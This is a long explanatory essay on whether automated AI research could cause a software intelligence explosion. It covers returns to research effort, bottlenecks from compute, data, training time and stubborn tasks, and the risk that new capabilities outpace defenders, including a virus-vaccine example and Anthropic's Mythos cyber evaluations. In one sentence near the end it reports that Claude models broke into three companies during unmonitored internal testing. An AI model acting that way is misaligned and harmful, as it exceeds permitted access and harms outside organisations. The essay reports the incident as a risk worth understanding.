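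With the same *r* of 1.39, the simpler formula gives 21 months instead of 17. Most of the difference comes from λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster. Economists usually assume that it would at most double the speed of progress, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponents come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill consider an exponent above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the data determine the ratio more precisely than either exponent. However, the timing depends on more than the ratio. If λ were 0.5 and *r* still 1.39, the tenfold speed-up would take three and a half years.

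The starting speed is also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill estimate that software progress in language models is about threefold a year, a doubling every 7.6 months. At that starting speed, the paper's 17 months would become 29.

Another choice makes the paper's result too slow. Chan and colleagues start at today's pace, which assumes that a lab would gain nothing at first from replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation would quickly cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. If the doubling time started at 1.5 months, progress would begin at three times the paper's figure for today and reach ten times that figure about four months later. The growth model can't give a plausible estimate of this first jump. With λ at 1.40, it implies that a thousandfold increase in researchers would immediately make progress about 16,000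 times faster.

So the 17 months could easily be wrong by a factor of two or perhaps more in either direction. The five-week figure depends only on choosing a tenfold speed-up as the milestone. In the same model, growth becomes a hundred times faster less than two months later, and a year of progress then takes under four days.

### Where the estimates of *r* come from

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For each field, they compared how fast research effort had grown with how fast the software had improved. They measured effort by the number of published papers. For software improvement, they had only an average rate at which the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen, and they assumed this rate was constant. They then used a statistical procedure to find values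 of λ and β that fit. If effort doubled twice while software efficiency doubled three times, *r* would be roughly 1.5.

The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and language models have the highest. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data for those fields are compatible with progress either fizzling out or accelerating.

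Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. Language models use many ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design for very deep networks that came from computer vision. A count of language papers misses the work behind those ideas, but a broader count would include thousands of papers that did nothing for language models. Ho and Whitfill think including academic research might raise their estimates, because academia has probably grown more slowly than the labs.

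The estimates also measure the compute needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. More efficient training makes a lab's systems more capable without increasing how many it can run. Chan and colleagues nonetheless assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". It could make the estimates too low, because one brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

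Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, which the September paper doesn't mention, based on OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while software efficiency in language models grew at 1.1. They gave compute about two thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending. If staff get the remaining third, research inputs grew at about 1.15 a year, and *r* is 1.1 divided by 1.15, or roughly 0.96.

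This is very close to the estimates based on papers, given how rough all of them are, but it is below 1. The central estimates above 1 therefore depend partly on using papers to measure effort. Ho and Whitfill's correction for a fixed stock of chips makes a much larger difference, cutting every estimate to about a third of its value, which puts them all below 1.

Eth and Davidson had used an earlier set of Epoch AI estimates in the same way. The central values were 1.4 for computer vision (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. They gave computer vision the most weight because they considered it the closest of the five to frontier AI.

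They then adjusted the numbers by judgement. The estimates ignored improvements made after a model's main training and captured new abilities poorly. Either flaw could mean that the true *r* was up to twice as high, so they arrived at a range of 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips might make much smaller gains.

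The geometric midpoint of that range is exactly 1, which fits the 50% chance Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill gave that the software loop would accelerate by itself. The September paper mentions that rising compute may have inflated the estimates of *r*, but its five-week calculation does not reduce *r* to account for this. An *r* of 1.39 is well inside Eth and Davidson's range and is reasonable to try, but the evidence makes it at most somewhat more likely than a value below 1.

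Progress could still be fast in the next year if *r* were below 1. Eth and Davidson give a case where software doubles in one month at the moment of full automation and *r* is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Despite this slowdown, the software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They think this is perhaps comparable to the yearly gain of the best AI systems at the time they wrote, including the gains from more hardware, and this improvement would come when AI could already do all AI research. Whether *r* is above or below 1 determines how the process ends, but its speed in the first year depends at least as much on the initial jump.

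### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the paper's version of the growth model, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6, and the infinite series adds up to about 19 months. At that point the software would be infinitely good. The tenfold speed-up always comes nine tenths of the way there, when the curve is already close to vertical. Chan and colleagues recognise that software cannot become infinitely good, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

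Ord traces this result to the model's equations, which treat self-improvement as continuous, so that even the smallest gain in software speeds up research immediately. In reality, improvement comes in rounds, because a better system can start work only once the lab has built it. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

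He first considers rounds of a fixed length. Only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount to the software's ability, so the total is finite at every date, however large the gains become. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum.

Even if rounds shrink towards zero, infinitely many of them may not fit into a finite time. Suppose the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many rounds would take forever. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Ord calls the requirement that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time the Zeno condition, after the ancient paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps.

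With *T*ₙ for the length of round *n* and Δ*A*ₙ for the gain it brings, his theorem is that ability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

- the sum of all the *T*ₙ is finite, and
- the sum of all the Δ*A*ₙ is infinite.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If round lengths shrink as 1/*n*, ability does not become infinite in finite time, even if each round multiplies ability *A* by 2^*A*. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, ability does become infinite in finite time, even if the gain per round shrinks as 1/*n*. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly the rounds get shorter.

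An old thought experiment by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. Suppose AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. For this to happen, people and machines would have to develop and manufacture a new generation of chips in days, then in seconds, then in even less time.

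Ord thinks it is highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that could improve AI differ enormously in length. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better main training run takes months. An agent can redesign the software around its own model in seconds, but that software is a tiny part of what makes a good AI researcher, and the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same.

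He therefore expects something other than a rush towards infinity. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. When rounds cannot get any shorter, growth settles at a steady rate, which may be far above today's. Later still, it levels off as AI approaches some limit. Models like the paper's have no place for this path, because in them any growth that keeps accelerating in percentage terms ends in infinity. In Ord's analysis, accelerating growth without an infinity is the normal case. (He also uses the letter *r* for something slightly different, the exponent 1 + λ − β. With the paper's numbers it is 1.39, almost the same as λ/β, but only because β happens to be close to 1.)

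### What the objection changes

Chan and colleagues do not predict infinite growth, and a note in their paper cites Ord on how the time between rounds of research could affect the dynamics. His argument does not affect the workforce estimate. It also does not contradict the idea that returns above 1 make growth speed up, since growth speeds up whether research happens in rounds or continuously.

The length of training runs does affect the timing. In the paper's calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a training run can now take three months. If every round took three months, with the paper's exponents and today's pace in the first round, growth would become ten times faster in the eleventh round, after about two and a half years instead of 17 months. The software would by then have improved a millionfold, compared with about 370-fold in the paper's version, so *r* would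 have to stay above 1 over a much larger total improvement. In the eleventh round, the new generation would have to be more than a hundred times better than the last.

The alternative is to shorten the rounds. If each round brought the same gain as today, it would have to shrink from about 90 days to 9 for progress to be ten times faster. Labs can improve a model in smaller ways between big training runs, so a fixed three months is probably too pessimistic. But the paper assumes no delay to get its 17 months, so that figure is at the fast end of the range.

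Ord's result also weakens one piece of the paper's evidence. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues to argue that tasks which resist automation need not prevent an explosion. That study gives conditions under which research labour grows to infinity in finite time. If rounds of research have a minimum length, this cannot happen even under those conditions, although growth could still be very fast.

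The paper recommends that governments obtain better estimates of *r*. Ord agrees that a measured value above 1 would be some evidence for an explosion, but only limited evidence, because the outcome depends on returns along the whole path and a lab can measure only the part it has already covered. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the start of a run to infinity, but the same pattern could continue for ever without reaching it. He suggests that labs also report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later training in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

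Ord is still concerned about the speed of AI research. At the end of his paper, he imagines that automation makes progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration. Each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, so a year's worth would again take about five weeks. A lab could reach that speed through a single large gain in research labour, even if *r* were no higher than 1.

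## What could slow or prevent the acceleration

The five-week calculation assumes that AI can do every research task and that chips, data and training time never limit the work. A shortage of compute could prevent an explosion altogether, while long training runs would mainly delay it.

### Compute for experiments

A lab with millions of AI researchers would have plenty of ideas, but it would need chips to test them. If its stock of chips stayed fixed, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting to run tests.

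How much a shortage of compute would slow AI research depends on how well extra labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs drivers and cars. Adding researchers without adding chips then achieves nothing. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips.

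Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) gives two opposite estimates of this elasticity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports them as 2.58 if all research compute counts, and −0.10, in effect zero, if the measure is experiments at the scale of the largest models.

The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 100 trials, each using 1% of the compute of its biggest training run. If small trials stay informative as models improve, better software reduces the compute each trial needs, so the lab can run more of them. If a trial always needs 1% of the compute of the biggest run, the lab can still run only 100 trials however good its software becomes, because better algorithms improve the trials and the biggest run by the same factor. Chan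 and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest runs.

Some evidence suggests that small trials can mislead. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 results Tadepalli uses, retrained old network designs with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and all other changes together contributed a factor of about 2.6. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high compute but fairly small ones at low compute, so a lab that tested it only on tiny models could have underrated it.

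Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, and that more research could improve these methods. Labs might also find experiments and approaches that need less compute, or improvements that need no experiments.

Better judgement would also help, because a lab that picks a good idea one time in five needs a tenth as many trials per success as a lab that does so one time in fifty. Better judgement could be the best way around a compute shortage, but today's models are weakest at choosing what to try.

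### Data after 2028

Labs have trained their models mostly on internet data and on examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

Models can get around both limits by generating their own attempts at a problem and learning from the ones that succeed. This works best where a computer can check the answer quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that models will improve at AI research as they did at mathematics. According to Patel, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours (quoted in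 *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith, 2026). He thinks results in AI research can also be checked, and that the field has plenty of easy gains left for a persistent system that knows many fields.

AI research results can be checked, but some checks require far more compute than others. Checking a formal proof takes little, while finding out whether a new design improves a frontier model may take a large training run. For AI research, a shortage of data is therefore largely a shortage of compute. In biology and other fields that depend on slow or costly experiments, a shortage of data could limit AI's progress even if AI research accelerated sharply.

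### Training runs that last months

A lab can't use a new model in its research until the main training run ends. If each run takes three months, the tenfold speed-up would take about two and a half years instead of 17 months.

Chan and colleagues mention two ways to shorten the wait. Labs can keep improving a model with further training after the main run, and they can use more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability with less training. However, a lab can use each efficiency gain only once. If training becomes twice as efficient, a lab that used to train for 90 days can produce a better model in the same time or an equally good one in 45 days. A lab that always chose the shorter run would produce models no better than its previous ones.

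The authors admit that nobody knows how far either method can go.

### Why a few stubborn tasks can cap the speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days of work, and AI can take over tasks that make up 90 of them. If AI does those tasks ten times faster, they take 9 days, and the whole project takes 19 days, making it about 5.3 times faster. If AI is a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, making it about 9.2 times faster. Even if AI does its part instantly, the other 10 days remain, so the project can't go more than ten times faster. Any further speed-up would have to come from the remaining work, and automating half of it would double the project's speed.

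A real lab has more flexibility. It can move its staff to the work that AI can't do, and use more of the work that AI does cheaply in place of work that needs people. Tadepalli gives a formula for the resulting cap. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and the lab has unlimited AI labour, its research capacity can be at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what its staff could achieve alone. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. At zero, the lab needs every task in fixed proportions, and the formula gives the same cap as the 100-day example.

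| Share of tasks AI can do | Cap if σ = 0 | Cap if σ = 0.5 | Cap if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | About 130,000 times |

The top row uses Anthropic's figure for August 2026. That figure leaves out work that Claude and staff do together, so the true cap was probably higher.

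The cap depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for AI research. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of how AI automates the economy. Such estimates draw on how easily machines replace labour in the economy as a whole, and AI research could be quite different.

Chan and colleagues reply that fast enough automation can stay ahead of such bottlenecks, because the cap rises whenever AI learns another task. They rely on the theoretical study by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which combines software and hardware research and so gives less support to an explosion driven by software alone. There are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow the rest.

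Some of the work that is hard to automate may not appear on any list of tasks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. He predicts that most intellectual jobs would not change suddenly even if AI automated every task. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They ship somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users get better software. This is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's rising automation figures as a measure of progress. It is weaker evidence about the future, because AI could also learn to do the work between tasks.

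### Tadepalli's model

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, published a model in October 2026 that accounts for both stubborn tasks and how fast AI becomes cheaper to run. Chan, Davidson and Sam Manning, who all helped write the September paper, gave feedback on the model.

The September paper's growth model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

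His model therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. If an AI system gets better at a task it could already do, that counts as efficiency.

An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency does, a lab gets ever more AI labour for the same tasks, but its progress is limited by the work that still needs people. The lab runs out of AI labour if only capability improves quickly. For example, a lab with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI systems equal to another 9,000 would have the equivalent of at most 10,000 researchers, even if AI could do every task. Automating more tasks spreads the same chips more thinly, and a workforce of fixed size can't keep accelerating research while ideas get harder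 to find.

Tadepalli turns this into two ratios, and an explosion requires both to be above 1:

*r*(efficiency) = *g*(efficiency) / *g*(research)

*r*(capability) = *k* × *s* × *g*(horizon) / ((1 − σ) × *g*(research))

Each *g* is a continuous yearly growth rate. The efficiency ratio measures returns to research effort, as in the five-week calculation, but is based mainly on the cost of running models instead of training them. The capability ratio compares how fast the cap rises with how fast research effort has grown.

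Tadepalli estimates the growth in research effort from staff numbers at frontier labs, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022 (a log growth rate of 0.86). His central estimate for efficiency growth is about 2.5-fold a year (0.92). The efficiency ratio is therefore 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, just above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The calculation then needs four inputs:

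- The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which makes *g*(horizon) 1.93 a year.
- Better software accounts for 46% of that growth, so *s* is 0.46. The rest comes from more training compute, which a software explosion would not have.
- The distribution of task lengths gives *k*, which is 1.31. At this value, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. The estimate comes from 96 METR tasks with measured human times, only 15 of them longer than four hours.
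- The elasticity σ is 0.61.

The capability ratio comes out at 3.45, well above 1. This fits the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, but the figure depends on METR's tasks having the same mix of lengths as real research.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from plausible ranges. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of cases, only the capability ratio in 37%, only the efficiency ratio in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that the 49% depends on the ranges he chose and is not the probability of an explosion. The data behind those ranges are too weak to support a precise probability.

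### Why efficiency matters most

The efficiency ratio is so close to 1 that a small error can change the outcome, while the capability ratio usually stays above 1 even after a large error. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with only 24% for knowing the other five inputs exactly. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

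Existing estimates of efficiency progress also differ widely. Tadepalli averages four of them, and the table shows what the efficiency ratio would be using each one alone.

| What the estimate measures | Weight | Yearly improvement | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, without hardware gains | 1/2 | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models to a fixed level, 2012–2023 | 1/6 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
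| Compute to train image classifiers to a fixed level | 1/6 | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1/6 | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives the cost of running models half the weight because it determines how many AI researchers a lab can run on its chips. That is reasonable, but the estimate of that cost covers only a few open models from April 2024 to November 2025. If all four had equal weight, the central ratio would fall to 0.92, below the threshold.

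The model also leaves out compute for experiments, possibly the most serious obstacle. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rate of 1.15 a year for research effort, which includes this compute, the efficiency ratio would fall to 0.80. In another respect the model could be too pessimistic, because it would count superhuman judgement about what to research only as an efficiency gain. It also assumes that some work always remains for people, so it does not describe the fully automated lab in the five-week calculation. Its most useful result is that rapid task automation, which most of the labs' published figures describe, would not be enough to cause an explosion.

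### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist who is usually optimistic about technology, estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He made this estimate in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), which appeared the day before the September paper. He still expects AI to progress very fast compared with almost any other technology.

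His strongest argument is that labs have sustained recent progress by using exponentially more money and compute. In a software explosion the number of chips stops growing, so better AI would have to make up for that lost growth before it could speed up progress. Ideas also get harder to find, so AI may have to keep improving just to maintain the current pace. On this view, a lab can automate a large share of its work and still see no explosion.

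Naam adds that AI is much worse at real research than tests suggest. In November he compared forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). At an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by public benchmarks were 33 times those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or roughly 20 months of progress if horizons double every four months. He also finds that the gap is growing, which would undermine the paper's mid-2028 forecast more than a constant delay would. But he gets the benchmark lengths by converting scores on another index into METR horizons, so the size of the gap depends partly on that conversion.

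Naam also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026). Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that adding more agents and compute to a problem brings more loss and repetition. Chan and colleagues concede that researchers may duplicate each other's work. They also note that economists have tested their growth models only against growth of a few percent a year, so the models may fail for extremely large amounts of research labour.

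Naam's claim that progress shows no sign of acceleration is now his weakest argument. In November, METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But Smith points out that METR used Anthropic's own index of AI ability instead of the better-known public one. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

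Even if METR is right, one doubling does not refute Naam's estimate, which is about whether the loop could sustain itself without growth in compute and spending. A lab can speed up because AI helps its staff while its compute and spending are still growing.

Naam agrees with Chan and colleagues that the present loop is too weak, but they disagree about how quickly it is getting stronger. Both draw on *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues. Naam uses a model from it to show how strong the loop is, and Chan and colleagues cite it when they write that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. A gap of five to ten times is only two to three doublings, but nobody has a good measure of how long each would take. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI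 and that better data are needed.

### What 25 AI researchers expected

People who work on AI are also split in the way that Naam and the September call are. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four used to. Nine were at universities, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

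Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many. Eleven named compute as a possible constraint, and five named data.

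Interviewees disagreed about whether steady improvements would be enough. Most researchers at frontier labs thought they would. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new breakthroughs, though one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work through a huge search over ways to train and run models. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in sixteen interviews.

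Neither group is neutral. Lab researchers see progress before it becomes public, but labs attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and the labs have investors to impress. Academics told the interviewers that their culture rewards criticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion can make a researcher look like a crank.

The sample is also small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews predate all the 2026 figures on automation. At the time, some participants said AI could handle software tasks of one or two hours, and they saw 40-hour projects as a milestone. By the following spring, METR's lower bound on the task length the best model could handle had reached 16 hours. That supports the researchers who expected steady gains in coding, but it doesn't settle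 whether AI can choose good research directions.

### How to tell whether an obstacle binds

An obstacle is a bottleneck if improving anything else does little to speed up research. Past data are a poor guide to which obstacles are bottlenecks because compute, staff and software all grew together. A better test would change one while holding the others steady. For example, a lab could give similar teams the same number of AI agents but different amounts of compute for experiments, then compare how much each team's results improve the lab's models.

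| Possible obstacle | Evidence that it binds | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | More agents bring few extra results unless the lab also adds chips | Results keep rising with the number of agents while experiment compute stays flat |
| Training time | Major runs still take about three months, and further training of the same model adds less and less | Runs get shorter without smaller gains per model, or further training brings gains as large as a new model |
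| Data | AI keeps improving in maths and coding but stalls where checking an answer is slow or costly | AI improves about as fast in fields without quick automatic checks |
| Tasks that resist automation | The share of work that needs people levels off, and faster AI no longer speeds up whole projects | That share keeps shrinking, and whole projects keep getting faster |
| Efficiency | The cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability falls too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of research | Each doubling of total research effort more than halves that cost, even with a fixed stock of chips |

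## New capabilities arriving faster than society can adapt

If AI research sped up sharply, dangers that are years away at today's pace could arrive within months, while many protective measures would take about as long as they do now. Chan and colleagues list biological and cyber attacks, labour-market disruption and loss of control over AI systems among the dangers that could arrive sooner. Governments would have less time to avoid a danger, for example by agreeing not to develop a capability, and everyone would have less time to adapt to it.

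This risk doesn't depend on *r* being above 1. A single lasting doubling in the pace of AI would halve the time left before each new danger, even if progress never accelerated again. Something like that may already have happened at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate of a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Three years of warning would shrink to about 28 months at the low end of that range and to one year at the high end.

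### How much warning would disappear

The table shows how long society would have before a dangerous capability arrived if it depended only on better AI software. The times in the third column come from the paper's growth model and are measured from when AI does all the research.

| Warning at today's pace | At twice today's pace | In the paper's growth model | At ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
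| 1 year | 6 months | 10 months | 5 weeks |
| 3 years | 18 months | 17 months | 16 weeks |
| 10 years | 5 years | 19 months | 1 year |

In the growth model, a danger that would otherwise be one year away arrives only two months early, because progress has had little time to accelerate. A danger ten years away arrives in 19 months, more than eight years early. Acceleration therefore most disrupts measures that take a long time, such as building vaccine factories or negotiating treaties, which governments can normally start long before they need them. The 19-month figure is a fast case, since it requires software to improve about a hundred-millionfold.

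Laws and careers can also fall behind. If AI moves at ten times today's pace, a law that takes two years to pass will come into force after the equivalent of 20 years of progress at today's pace. A worker who retrains for two years could find that AI can now do the new job too. Employers would probably need much longer than two years to put each new system to use, so the labour market would change more slowly than the technology. But they could stop hiring for a job as soon as they expected AI to take it over.

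### The virus and the vaccine

Chan and colleagues expect the mismatch to be worst where protection depends on physical work that AI can't speed up much. They give the example of a virus and its vaccine, both of which AI could help people design faster. The virus then spreads on its own, but people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

Suppose a new virus has infected 100 people, and the total doubles every five days. As long as most people are still susceptible, it reaches 6,400 after 30 days, about 410,000 after 60 days and about 26 million after 90 days. Suppose also that a factory makes a million doses a day. It produces 30 million doses each month, and doubling that output requires a second factory.

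Faster design would still help the defenders a great deal. If AI cut a month from vaccine design, vaccination would begin after 60 days instead of 90, with 410,000 people infected instead of 26 million. However, AI could not remove the 60 days of testing, production and delivery, during which infections double 12 times.

AI's main effect on the attacking side could be to make outbreaks more frequent, because more people would be able to cause one. Ten times as many outbreaks would need roughly ten times as many doses and people to give them. The comparison is slightly unfair to the defenders because it starts at the release and leaves out the time an attacker must first spend on difficult laboratory work.

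Chan and colleagues also warn that models with strong biological abilities could appear before labs have adequate safeguards against misuse. At today's pace, a lab might have a year to close such a gap before the next big jump in ability, but at ten times that pace it would have about five weeks.

They are more hopeful about computer security, where attack and defence are both largely digital and could both move at the speed of AI. In a note, they add that human procedures could still slow defenders down. Attackers can act without anyone's approval, but even after an AI system finds a flaw and writes a fix, a hospital has to check that the fix doesn't disrupt its equipment and choose a time to take its systems offline.

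### What happened with Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos is an example of a sudden jump in ability. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic held back the model's release because it found the model's potential for cyberattacks too hazardous.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, evaluated an early version called Mythos Preview. It was the first model to solve both of the institute's "end-to-end cyber ranges", simulated networks on which an attacker has to carry out a complete attack, including Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had solved. It was also the only model to complete all the institute's tasks of more than eight hours within a deliberately low limit. Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* quotes Logan Graham of Anthropic, who reported these results, called the model a "step change" and said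 that a separate evaluation by the security company XBOW supported this.

Anthropic has an interest in presenting its model as powerful, but outsiders ran both evaluations. Results from a simulated network are still a poor guide to how the model would perform against a company with an alert security team.

Graham heads Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for working with partner organisations to fix security flaws. It was meant to let defenders use the model to repair software before attackers had anything similar. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House then asked Anthropic not to widen access further, apparently because it feared that the model's abilities would reach the wrong people. Such a restriction also keeps the model from organisations outside the programme that have software to repair. By June, Anthropic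 had a sister model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that screen for dangerous uses. The full Mythos 5 still went to selected partners first.

Restricting a model's release also does not limit its use inside the lab. Alan Chan said at a press briefing in Washington on 29 September, the day after the paper appeared, that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Claude models broke into three companies while Anthropic was testing them without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. So a new capability can do harm before outside defenders know it exists.

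### A Mythos every month

If a jump like Mythos now takes about a year, at ten times today's pace there would be one every five weeks.

The number of responses defenders have to run at once is the length of each response divided by the time between jumps in capability. Suppose they need four months to repair most of the flaws a new model finds. With one new model a year, they finish eight months before the next one arrives. With one a month, they are always dealing with four models at once and do twelve times as much repair work over the year. If each response takes a year instead of four months, they are always dealing with twelve models at once.

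A backlog would build up quickly. Suppose each new model reveals 1,000 serious flaws and the people who maintain the software can fix 250 a month. If one model arrives each year, they clear the list in four months. If one arrives each month, the backlog grows by 750 flaws a month and reaches 9,000 after a year.

That calculation is probably too pessimistic in assuming that each model finds as many new flaws as the last. Earlier repairs would leave fewer to find in old software, and AI could also write many of the fixes. But maintainers would still have to check each fix, and users would have to install it. AI is writing a great deal of new software too, which has its own flaws.

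The defenders' head start might shrink too. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones. In the example above, that is just enough time for the repairs. If open models stayed the same amount of progress behind, a tenfold speed-up would cut the gap to 12 days. But the gap could also widen, because the leading lab would have millions of AIs doing research and the makers of open models might not. Defenders would then have more time, but a lot of power would be concentrated in one company.

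Anthropic and the White House would also have to decide every month who could use the newest model. If they took six weeks to decide, the next model would arrive before they had finished.

### Signs that defenders are already under strain

The effects of hurried defence were already visible in late 2026. In November, *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, noted another rise in cyber incidents (Zvi, 2026). Most came with assurances that the cause was not an attack but, for example, AI overloading a system or a rushed security fix crashing it.

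If those explanations are true, the rise in incidents does not mean that attackers are exploiting flaws more often. Faster patching would also have a drawback, because it leaves less time to test fixes. The evidence is weak, though, because it is one writer's impression of one week, and companies have good reasons to deny being hacked. Mowshowitz himself sounds sarcastic about the assurances.

The other case concerns encryption, which protects payments, messages and software updates. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that in early December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, issued their own statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity.

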